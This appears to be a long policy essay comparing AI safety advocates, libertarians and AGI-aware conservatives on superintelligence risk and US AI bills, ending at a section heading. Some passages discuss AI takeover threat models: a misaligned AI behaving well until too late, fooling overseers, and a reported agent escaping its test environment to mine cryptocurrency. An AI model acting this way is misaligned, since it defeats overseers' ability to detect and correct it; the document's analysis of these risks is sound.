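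A ban on superintelligence has support well beyond MIRI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported in autumn 2025 that 50,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a moratorium. The centre is best known for its one-sentence statement of 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing that statement does not commit anyone to a ban, and the centre's political arm has worked for much milder measures, including SB 1047.

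Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI development alone. He says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. As of July, Kokotajlo disagreed. His group's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 through what Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Kokotajlo thinks alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, is probably solvable in about a decade if human-level AI researchers help. A delay is valuable on that view, but it would only postpone the disaster if alignment cannot be solved.

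By September, Kokotajlo was telling Der Spiegel that "we essentially have to shut AI development down" until someone finds a safe path. He said people don't understand AI well enough to regulate it with a scalpel and separate the good from the bad. Yet his policy wish list also includes whistleblower protections, chip tracking and a limit on the share of computing power that companies may use for research. An advocate who wants a halt may still work for a disclosure law, so it is hard to infer advocates' final goals from the bills they currently support. Libertarians who fear that a modest rule will lead to broader restrictions are sometimes right about what its supporters hope for.

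### Toner on the habit of central control

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman in 2023, made one of the sharper criticisms of the safety camp in her May 2025 Substack essay, *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI*. She had read Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* on Adam Thierer's recommendation and found that it explained what irritates people about her own side.

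Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, suggests that Postrel's contrast between dynamists and stasists better captures what bothers critics of safety advocates than the charges that advocates are hostile to technology or unusually afraid of risk. Dynamists would leave the future open, while stasists want someone in charge and a board to approve new ideas. People on the left and the right can be either. Toner thinks the two charges are wrong because many advocates are early adopters who admire the Industrial Revolution, and many like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff.

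Toner does not think AI safety is inherently stasist, but she sees stasist thinking in several parts of it. Her least favourite example is Nick Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world", in which he compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. A black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation, and Bostrom concludes that a general defence against black balls would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. She also points to the long-unquestioned assumption that fewer leading AI projects are better, perhaps ideally only one. A single project would mean no race and less for regulators to watch. But whoever ran it would have enormous power, and most of the plans she has heard put off deciding what should happen next.

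Toner's list also includes the licensing campaign of 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that introduced the approach, offered licensing as one of several options, but people worried about extinction treated it as their standard recommendation for months. Toner co-organised two workshops that August on how such a system might work. They concluded that it was not feasible, at least then.

She does not side with the libertarians in the end. She expects many safety advocates to answer that "dynamism doesn't help you if all the humans are dead or totally disempowered", and she agrees with them. But she argues that preventing this by giving a few people lasting control would also be a failure. To find remedies that avoid such control, she uses Postrel's tests for good rules, which include letting people act on their own knowledge, protecting criticism and allowing enforceable commitments.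 Transparency does well on these tests because outsiders can use the information as they choose. Whistleblower protection, a market of independent auditors and open models also fit, although she wants some precautions before the release of the most advanced open models.

Plan A shows how far safety advocates have accepted this criticism. Toner credits Kokotajlo as an early voice on concentrated power, and his plan would let companies in several countries reach the frontier, with each country regulating its own. It would also give rival governments kill switches for each other's new data centres and cap economic growth at one doubling a year. Semafor quotes Kokotajlo as saying, "We're not exactly de-growthers," but Postrel would probably not recognise his plan as dynamism.

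Toner admits that she has no full solution, and her tests help least with the hardest case, a true black ball. If one exists, she thinks humanity is probably doomed anyway. She suspects that most dangerous technologies are some shade of grey, whose risk depends on how society handles them. MIRI's case for a halt assumes that superintelligence, built with anything like today's methods, is very close to black.

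### Whether a speculative risk can justify coercion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash because it has records of millions of crashes. Nobody has records of AI takeovers, or a tested theory for calculating how likely they are, so any estimate is a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

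The advocates' own estimates partly support this objection. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. MIRI regards extinction as the default result of superintelligence. These estimates address somewhat different questions, but their spread suggests that they depend heavily on judgement.

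Advocates can reply that the law already coerces people because of risk. The police may arrest a drunk driver who has hit nobody. Even negligence law, which libertarians prefer to new regulation, weighs harms by their probability. In a 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss, or B < PL. When the loss is millions of lives, even a small probability can justify a burdensome precaution. But the formula does not provide a way to estimate P, and courts know far more about barges breaking loose in a harbour, as in Hand's case, than about AGI.

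A better reply is that more coercive rules should require stronger evidence. Fist and Khan want measures that impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the dangers of automated AI research prove unlikely. A duty to report incidents easily meets that standard. It would also produce some of the missing records, so uncertainty about the risk is a reason to adopt it. An international halt would impose a heavy burden if the danger were unreal, so its supporters need much stronger evidence.

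A draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in autumn 2026, made it a practical question how much proof to demand. To stop a training run, the Commerce Secretary would have had to persuade a federal court that the risk was imminent and explain specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe. The order would have expired after 45 days. The government can usually prove when a disaster will happen only when very little time is left. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, doubts that a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction in the following year would clearly meet the bill's standard of "present or impending". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected the draft as far too weak. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft was meant for discussion and that the company would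 revise parts of it.

Advocates of a halt have a harder problem with evidence because of the hidden failures Kokotajlo describes. If a dangerous system would behave well until it was too late, years of good behaviour should not reassure anyone, and a sceptic can fairly ask what evidence would. One possible answer is a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings, which would let testers check for danger without relying on its behaviour. Kokotajlo's plan includes that research, but he does not expect it to succeed in time without a slowdown.

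## AGI-aware conservatism and what it shares with each side

Dean Ball and Samuel Hammond accept much of what safety advocates say about how fast AI is improving and how much will change because of it, but they oppose most of the rules that advocates want. They also disagree with each other, mainly about how dangerous superintelligence is and how much the state should do about it. Ball explained his views at length in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, and Hammond set out his in *Ninety Five Theses on AI*, a list of short claims published in 2024.

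### Ball's forecast

Ball said in the interview that AI was on course to reach general superintelligence in five to ten years, "maybe a little bit longer". He does not expect the almost godlike machine he associates with Nick Bostrom, one that could design sophisticated nanomachines by thought alone. He argues that some problems require access to the physical world, and that connecting AI to laboratories, factories and machines will take a long time.

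He also expects AI to speed up AI research, though less explosively than Daniel Kokotajlo expects. As of that December, he thought models would soon be able to code and run many experiments without getting stuck, but would take longer to be able to form a big hypothesis and pursue it for weeks or months. He expected at least five years, and quite possibly ten, of scarce computing power, which an automated researcher needs both for its own reasoning and for its experiments. He also expects diminishing returns, because researchers have probably found many of the easy improvements.

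Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose thinking takes up eight years of a ten-year research programme, and building and testing things takes the other two. If AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the eight years shrink to about a month, but the two years of building and testing remain. The programme finishes almost five times as fast, which is far short of a hundredfold speedup but still quick for any government that has to respond to it.

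### What worries Ball

Ball takes misuse seriously. He ridicules the view that only the attacker would be responsible for an AI-aided pandemic: "the terrorist is liable for the pandemic, and I look forward to suing them." He thinks AI companies have a duty to reduce such risks, and he wants other defences in case they fail. Companies that make DNA to order would screen the sequences and check customers' identities. Governments would watch for outbreaks, buildings would have better ventilation, and manufacturers would be ready to produce new vaccines quickly. He admits that each of these defences is imperfect.

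Ball also agrees with safety advocates that the threat of lawsuits does too little to prevent disasters that would cost more than a company is worth. He likes liability as a way to govern AI while so much is uncertain, but he calls this weakness the standard argument for regulation.

He also worries about concentrated power. He said that if OpenAI were worth $50 trillion, it would be "a really big problem for us", and compared the prospect to the family-owned conglomerates that dominate South Korea's economy. This fear is partly why he began defending open-weight models.

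He spoke at more length about people losing their economic role. In his account, growth was a decent guide to human wellbeing for most of the history of capitalism because capital and labour were in balance. He expects GDP to be much higher in 2040, but the gains may not reach people if AI does most of the thinking they are now paid for. In his dark version of that future, a few people own the AI companies. Others collect rents from legal chokepoints, such as a rule that a human lawyer must appear in court. Most people are left with something like a gift economy of home care, religious practice and sex work.

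Ball's precedent is the invention of farming. On one reading of the evidence from nutrition, bone density and height, early farmers were worse off than the hunter-gatherers before them because landowners gained so much power over everyone else. Ball finds this reading persuasive but acknowledges that scholars dispute it. A similar concentration of power could happen with AI even if no AI system disobeyed anyone.

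### Why he expects no violent takeover

Ball thinks a model is unlikely to turn on humanity, mostly because of incentives. War is expensive and destroys some of what the winner hoped to gain, whereas trade can leave both sides better off, and Ball observes that the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses. He therefore guesses that an AI with roughly human intelligence that wanted resources and power would get them by creating enormous economic value. He compares AI in that world to "the market", which financial journalists already write about as if it were a character.

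An AI that preferred violence would also need a way to act in the physical world. Ball thinks it will take decades to connect AI to enough physical systems for the kind of takeover people imagine. The United States plans to keep some of its nuclear submarines in service until the 2050s. He expects current efforts to link the military's equipment through common software to take 15 or 20 years, maybe more, even if they succeed.

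The best reply to the trade argument starts from Ball's concession that it would be very hard to distinguish a world in which aligned AI is creating wealth from one in which misaligned AI is doing so. A safety advocate would say that this is Kokotajlo's hidden failure applied to trade, since an AI with the wrong goals would trade only as long as trade was its best option. The East India Company also began as a trading business, in 1600, but two centuries later it ruled much of India with an army about twice the size of Britain's.

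As AI becomes more capable, trading with people could stop being its best option. Suppose a piece of land can support either a worker who produces $50,000 a year or a data centre that produces $5 million. Under comparative advantage, the worker and the AI can still gain from trading with each other, but this doesn't guarantee that the worker will earn enough to live on or that the AI will leave him the land. He keeps it only while the AI would lose more by taking it than the land is worth, which depends on people retaining enough power to enforce their property rights.

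Slow diffusion is a better argument, but it holds only for a limited time. By Ball's dates, superintelligence arrives in five to ten years and the military finishes connecting its equipment in 15 to 20. That leaves between five and 15 years in which a hostile AI would lack control of the weapons. The delay helps if people use it to discover that the AI is hostile. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also showed that AI agents can break into another company's systems without controlling any physical machinery, although the damage fell far short of a takeover.

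Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that governments might choose to give AI control of their weapons. If AI makes military decisions much faster than officers can, each country will feel pressure to let it, and an AI that already commanded the forces could stage a coup without an uprising. Ball replied that during his months in the White House, the problem was getting the military to use AI at all. He doubted that a democratic leader would give up that much control. His experience is good evidence about the next few years, but weaker evidence about what a government would do after a rival had automated its forces.

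In a 2026 essay, Ball named four obstacles to an AI takeover. The AI would need capital, would face systems too complex to predict, would need knowledge that people deliberately hide, and would keep running into human oversight. He thinks these obstacles together make existential risk from AI highly unlikely. The Substack writer alont responds to each obstacle in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*.

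On capital, the reply cites ROME, an agent built by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, which escaped its test environment during training and began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. On complexity, it argues that an AI need not predict the world perfectly, because people reshape the world without perfect predictions and the AI would only have to do better than they do. Overseers are useful only if they realise what they are dealing with and can't be fooled.

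The exchange about hidden knowledge is the most evenly matched, because Ball understates how easily secrets leak and alont understates how hard they are to use. Ball's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, much of whose expertise exists only in its employees' heads. In reply, alont points out that nine TSMC engineers were caught in 2025 photographing confidential process diagrams, and that at least eight Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project. But the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, even with a state's factories and scientists.

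Ball's emphasis on the combination of obstacles is a claim about probability. If an AI had an even chance of overcoming each of the four obstacles, and the chances were independent, it would overcome all four about 6 percent of the time. The chances probably are not independent, because an AI clever enough to fool its overseers would also find it easier to get money and secrets. There might also be many attempts. With 20 independent attempts at 6 percent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent. Ball could answer that early failures would alert people and make later attempts harder. This answer shares the libertarian faith in trial and error, and it works only if people notice the early failures and survive them.

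Biology is the exception to much of this, since a pathogen would spread without robots or military hardware. Ball concedes that an AI-designed bioweapon is a plausible route to extinction, and points out that defences against human bioterrorists would also help against it.

### How much depends on loss of control

Ball's answers give some support to Wiblin's impression that how plausible people find loss of control predicts their views on AI governance better than anything else. Wiblin asked Ball what policy he would want if he were really worried about a given threat. On rogue AI, Ball began with the view he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that a model might awaken during training and kill everyone, and that alignment might take a century to solve. He said someone very confident of that should want a global pause, although he considers one effectively impossible. For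 a weaker form of the worry, he described licences for large-scale computing and surveillance of all the world's computing power, much as governments control uranium.

So loss of control does look like a crux for Ball, at least when the probability is high. He rejects a pause and licences partly because he rejects the forecast behind them. He also objects to the surveillance, global governance and limits on what people may do with computers that they would require, and he would need a good deal of persuading to accept these.

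The disagreement shrinks at lower probabilities. Wiblin estimated the chance of a rogue-AI catastrophe at around 10 percent and did not think it called for anything so drastic. He proposed more research on alignment and on the internal workings of models, transparency rules, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that all of these would be beneficial in many circumstances, but he worried that one malicious person building a rogue AI might be enough to destroy the world, in which case something like the International Atomic Energy Agency would be needed. Wiblin replied that well-behaved AI systems with more computing power might be able to fend off a rogue one, and Ball thought that might work.

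Beliefs about loss of control therefore help explain who wants a pause or a licensing system, but not who wants research and disclosure. Even for the stronger measures there are exceptions, such as Maxwell Tabarrok, who takes the risk seriously but opposes regulation because he distrusts governments more. Hammond fits Wiblin's pattern better, since he is more worried about superintelligence than Ball is and more willing to use the state.

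### Hammond's version

Hammond wrote in 2024 that AI progress was accelerating and would stay faster than in the previous 12 months for the foreseeable future. He thought that larger language models trained on human writing would approach human ability but not exceed it. To go further, developers would need reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and being rewarded for success. Like Ball, he doubted that AGI would suddenly become godlike, because computing power would run short. But he thought self-improving AI could become dangerously powerful on existing hardware. In a later interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he said AGI was "quite near" and would force institutional changes like those of earlier technological revolutions, but in much less time.

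Hammond's main subject is institutions. In *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023), he warned a House subcommittee that legitimate uses of AI could overwhelm the government. The Food and Drug Administration approves about 50 new drug molecules in a typical year, and he asked what it would do with 5,000 or 50,000. AI agents could also file so many freedom-of-information requests that an agency could no longer answer them.

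Hammond also argues in the theses that legislators wrote existing laws on the assumption that officials would enforce them imperfectly. If AI makes enforcement cheap, the same laws will become much stricter without anyone having voted for the change. Drivers tolerate a speed limit when the police stop one speeding driver in a thousand, but it would seem much harsher if they were fined every time they went one mile an hour over it. Hammond concludes that most sectors need deregulation, and a libertarian would agree.

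Libertarians would be less happy with Hammond's views on superintelligence. He calls creating one "inherently dangerous and destabilizing", however hard or easy alignment turns out to be, and a direct threat to the sovereign. He also thinks it is avoidable, because people could use advanced AI to cure diseases and speed up science without building a unified superintelligence. In 2024 he thought two or three American companies were driving the race to build one. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating*, he also discussed the idea that superintelligence is an ideological goal.

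Ball is more fatalistic. He says that people lost control of technology 200 years ago, or perhaps 50,000, and he admires the philosophers Michael Oakeshott and Friedrich Hayek for accepting that society is a vessel with no destination and no helmsman. If Hammond is right that a few companies are making a choice, a government can bargain with them or restrain them, but it has much less to act on if Ball is right that nobody is in control.

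These views fit oddly into American party politics. In one of his theses, Hammond argued that the more someone expects AI to go badly by default, the more they should favour a second Trump term, because its results would vary more widely. This makes sense for someone nearly certain of disaster, who has little to lose from a gamble, but much less sense for someone like Wiblin, who puts the risk at 10 percent, because wider variation could also turn a good outcome into a bad one.

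### Where Hammond would use the state

In his 2023 testimony, Hammond supported the part of President Biden's executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Hammond told the subcommittee that the higher threshold was about a hundred times the computing used for GPT-4, though outside estimates put it nearer five times. He thought this threshold would affect the few companies trying to build AGI and almost no one else.

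Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Many conservatives disliked that, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hammond admitted that using the act might be controversial but thought the risk to national security warranted it. He argued in *Ninety Five Theses on AI* that even people who doubt AGI is near should value the disclosures, because information collected now gives a government more options later. Fist and Khan make much the same argument for preparing early.

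Ball, by contrast, thinks compute thresholds are "going to age really poorly" and would rather identify companies by their research and development spending. He would have private bodies supervise AI companies and the government oversee those bodies, rather than have a central regulator.

They also want different things from government in the long run. Ball hopes that AI will take over the technocratic work and leave a much smaller state, closer to that of the eighteenth century, when the federal government had about 1,000 employees. Hammond also wants agencies to automate, but he told Congress that the goal should not be to shrink the bureaucracy for its own sake, and he would use the time saved to get more done. For example, the Federal Trade Commission's health care division had about 30 lawyers to police competition across the whole industry, and he wanted AI to help them read subpoenaed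 emails.

### Agreement with safety advocates

- Short timelines: nearly full agreement. Ball and Hammond both expect AGI soon enough to plan for it now. Ball's five to ten years for superintelligence is longer than Kokotajlo's forecast, but well within the 20 years after which MIRI would be surprised. They disagree more about how suddenly AI will improve once it can do AI research.
- Large stakes: partial agreement. Ball compares the changes ahead to writing a new constitution, and Hammond doubts that the institutions that follow will have much continuity with liberal democracy. Many safety advocates fear extinction above all. Ball worries more about a world in which people survive but no longer have much to do or much power.
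- Biological and cyber misuse: full agreement about the danger, and a good deal about the remedies. Ball says that anyone who believes in catastrophic misuse should want many of the same precautions as someone who fears rogue AI. Hammond told Congress that models able to help create biological agents or cyberweapons deserved special attention.
- Transparency: full agreement on the principle, partial on what comes next. Ball wants companies to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they find. He also wants them to publish how they intend their models to behave and how often the models comply. Disclosure informs outsiders, and it makes a company think harder about promises that a court might later read. Many advocates want the same information so that a regulator can act on it.

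In *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* (2024), the AI safety advocate Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Hammond that most regulation deserves scepticism or at best ambivalence, but still found the case for oversight of the frontier laboratories "overwhelming".

### Agreement with libertarians

- Distrust of agencies: partial agreement. Ball fears that teachers' unions and other interest groups would turn a safety regulator into a tool for protecting jobs from AI. He also thinks that AI may make some regulation unnecessary. He told WBUR's *Why America isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026) that zoning exists because property owners can't all negotiate with one another, and that AI agents might one day negotiate for them. But he accepts that government is well placed to deal with catastrophic risks, and Hammond would give it more to do than Ball would.
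- A default of freedom: full agreement for most uses of AI, partial at the frontier. Ball thinks existing rules already restrict AI too much, as when a safety regulation requires a person to do an inspection that a drone could do. He and Hammond would both treat the companies building the most powerful models as a special case. Thierer allows exceptions too, but he demands more evidence before he makes one.
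- Fear of lasting bad rules: full agreement about the problem, partial about the solution. Hammond writes that rules suit a particular way of producing things and go out of date when technology changes quickly. He concludes that officials need discretion while events are moving fast. But discretion is just what Thierer and Neil Chilson objected to when the Commerce Department put Anthropic's models under export control.

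Ball is closer to the libertarians on arbitrary power than Hammond's argument for discretion would suggest. WBUR reported in April 2026 that he saw the Trump administration's strong-arming of technology companies as a foundational threat to the country. He had already discussed with Persuasion the danger of mass domestic surveillance and one such case of strong-arming, the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's models. Two months after the WBUR programme, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public stake in AI in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), because it would give the federal government significant control. A libertarian, a conservative who expects superintelligence and a safety advocate who fears concentrated power can all object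 to state control of the best models, but they differ over whether a company should control them instead.

### The three camps compared

The table uses one or two people to represent each position, and others in the same camp might answer differently. Most of the entries for Ball and Hammond predate the events of 2026, including Ball's move to OpenAI.

| Claim | Libertarian sceptics | AGI-aware conservatives | AI safety advocates |
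|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is likely within about ten years | Doubtful. Thierer, in his collected articles, calls powerful AGI hypothetical. | Yes. Ball told 80,000 Hours so, and Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology it was near. | Yes. Kokotajlo, in his July 2026 interview, expected full automation of AI research by about the end of 2028. |
| AI could escape human control | Divided. Weiss-Blatt and co-authors see a technopanic, while Maxwell Tabarrok's 2024 essay takes the risk seriously. | Divided. Ball told 80,000 Hours it was unlikely. Hammond sounds more worried in *Ninety Five Theses on AI*. | Yes. Christiano, in his 2026 essay, calls the Hugging Face attack a partial rehearsal. |
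| Biological or cyber misuse is a serious danger | Some agree. Frazier warned in May 2026 about releasing the strongest hacking tools. | Yes. Ball said so to 80,000 Hours, and Hammond said so to Congress. | Yes. Wiblin raised bioweapons with Ball on 80,000 Hours. |
| Frontier developers should disclose their safety work | Some are open to it. Pethokoukis, in his 2026 article, prefers a report card to a permission slip. | Yes. Ball argued for it on 80,000 Hours, as Hammond did in Congress. | Yes. Toner favours transparency in her 2025 essay. |
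| Government should require safety tests of frontier models | No. Dalton, in *Containment Failure*, wants better engineering instead of more oversight bodies. | Divided. Hammond supported it. Ball told 80,000 Hours he preferred private supervisors under public oversight. | Yes, and often more. Kokotajlo told Der Spiegel that a few external auditors were not enough. |
| Early rules are likely to do lasting harm | Yes. Thierer's 2023 study blames regulation for holding back nuclear power. | Mostly yes. Ball told 80,000 Hours so. Hammond makes an exception for frontier companies in *Ninety Five Theses on AI*. | Mostly no. Fist and Khan argue that some options will disappear without early preparation. |
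| Governments should ban superintelligence | No. Thierer and Thielman attacked such a bill in September 2026. | Ball rejected a pause on 80,000 Hours. Hammond calls superintelligence avoidable in *Ninety Five Theses on AI* but proposes no ban there. | Divided. Miotti wants a ban, while Kokotajlo's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040. |

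## How the three camps lined up on actual bills

Between 2024 and 2026, three state bills proposed safety duties for AI developers, and two federal measures were meant to block such state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would do both. Dean Ball and the safety advocates agreed fairly closely on what developers should disclose but disagreed about whether states may require more than Congress does.

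### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

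Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill. Adam Thierer and Ball opposed it, and Ball titled his February 2024 essay about it "California's Effort to Strangle AI". Other opinion did not split neatly along party lines, as Elon Musk supported the bill and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses.

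Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended transparency. Wiener built SB 53 on their report. The bill requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Wiener dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audits and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

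Encode sponsored this bill too, and Anthropic endorsed it. Ball wrote in August 2025 that its drafters had respected technical reality and shown some restraint, a marked change from his view of SB 1047. By then, the libertarian think tanks were putting much of their effort into persuading Congress to override state AI laws.

SB 53 is good evidence that Ball and the safety advocates agree about transparency. But it was an easy case, because the largest developers already published much of what the law requires.

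### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of the budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years, and it put no federal safety rules in their place. Senator Ted Cruz's version would have taken funding from states that enforced such laws (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*).

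Thierer argued for a moratorium before a House subcommittee that month, mainly because he worried that developers would face a patchwork of conflicting state rules. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The patchwork exists, but the number of bills exaggerates it, because most of the bills did not become law and many state AI laws deal with matters such as deepfakes that have little to do with training a frontier model.

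Safety advocates opposed the moratorium because states were passing rules and Congress was not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt when AI was changing so fast.

Populist conservatives opposed the moratorium for other reasons. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to keep a 2024 law in her state, Tennessee, that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley saw the moratorium as a gift to technology companies they already distrusted. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. The conservative operative Mike Davis later summed up the populists' concerns as "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" (quoted in Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

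That list does not include loss of control. The two groups became allies because the moratorium was so broad that it threatened child-safety and voice-cloning laws as well as laws about catastrophic risk. Most populists would have had much less reason to object to a narrower measure that displaced only frontier safety laws.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. The opposition was less solid than that margin suggests. Days earlier, Blackburn had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions. After she backed out, Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium. By September, according to Butler, he was saying the idea was "not at all dead".

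Blackburn's next move suggests that the populists objected mainly to the terms of preemption. In March 2026 she led a proposal called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Lennett describes as an attempt to combine preemption of state laws with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. She had first objected that the states would give up their laws and get nothing in return. Several safety advocates later made much the same objection about catastrophic risk.

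### An executive order, and a Republican bill in Utah

President Trump next tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

A president cannot repeal a state law by himself. Federal statutes, and rules that agencies issue under them, can displace state law, but a court has to agree that the two conflict. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, made this objection within days. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a theory that would help the president. It proposed to treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's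 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

Colorado replaced its law in May 2026 with a milder one based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in August 2025, months before the order, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change, and it may be less of a success for the administration than it looks.

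Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the order attacked state safeguards without offering a federal replacement. Some MAGA Republicans opposed it too, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes. The order is awkward for libertarians because it uses presidential discretion to pursue a goal that Thierer shares. He and Neil Chilson objected to that kind of discretion six months later, when the Commerce Department used it against Anthropic.

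Utah's HB 286 tested whether the White House would accept a modest state law from its own party. Its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican who used to work at Google. The bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

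Apart from the child protection plan, HB 286 is close to SB 53, and Ball had also recommended a published safety plan. But on 12 February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

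The White House called the bill unfixable, which implied that it objected to Utah regulating frontier developers at all, rather than to a particular duty that could be amended. In this case it was less willing to accept a transparency law than Ball was, though he had drafted its AI Action Plan. Republican voters do not seem to have held the bill against Fiefia. In June he won 69.5 percent of the vote in a primary against a sitting state senator, though he may have won for reasons unrelated to AI.

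### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released on 4 June 2026. The draft combined safety duties for large developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI models.

Safety advocates liked the draft's duties far more than its freeze on state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. One safety group said the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Business groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft.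 Critics of its preemption clause included the AFL-CIO union federation and the consumer group Public Citizen (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). From the free-market side, Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that Congress would not displace state laws without a bipartisan deal.

The sponsors then split up the draft and introduced its main safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

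| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on the abilities, intended uses and risks of each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
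| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Give a licensed independent verification organisation continuing access to assess its safety work |

The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. The verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they must be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

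The Secretary could then suspend work on the model, or its use, for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, but could be renewed. Companies could challenge a final order in court, but could bring a separate court challenge to a preliminary order only on constitutional grounds.

Libertarians might dislike that power but like the limit that comes with it. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except by this procedure. But the limit might not have stopped the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, because it would not apply if a president gave a different reason, such as keeping the technology away from a rival country.

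### Section 9(b) and the federal floor

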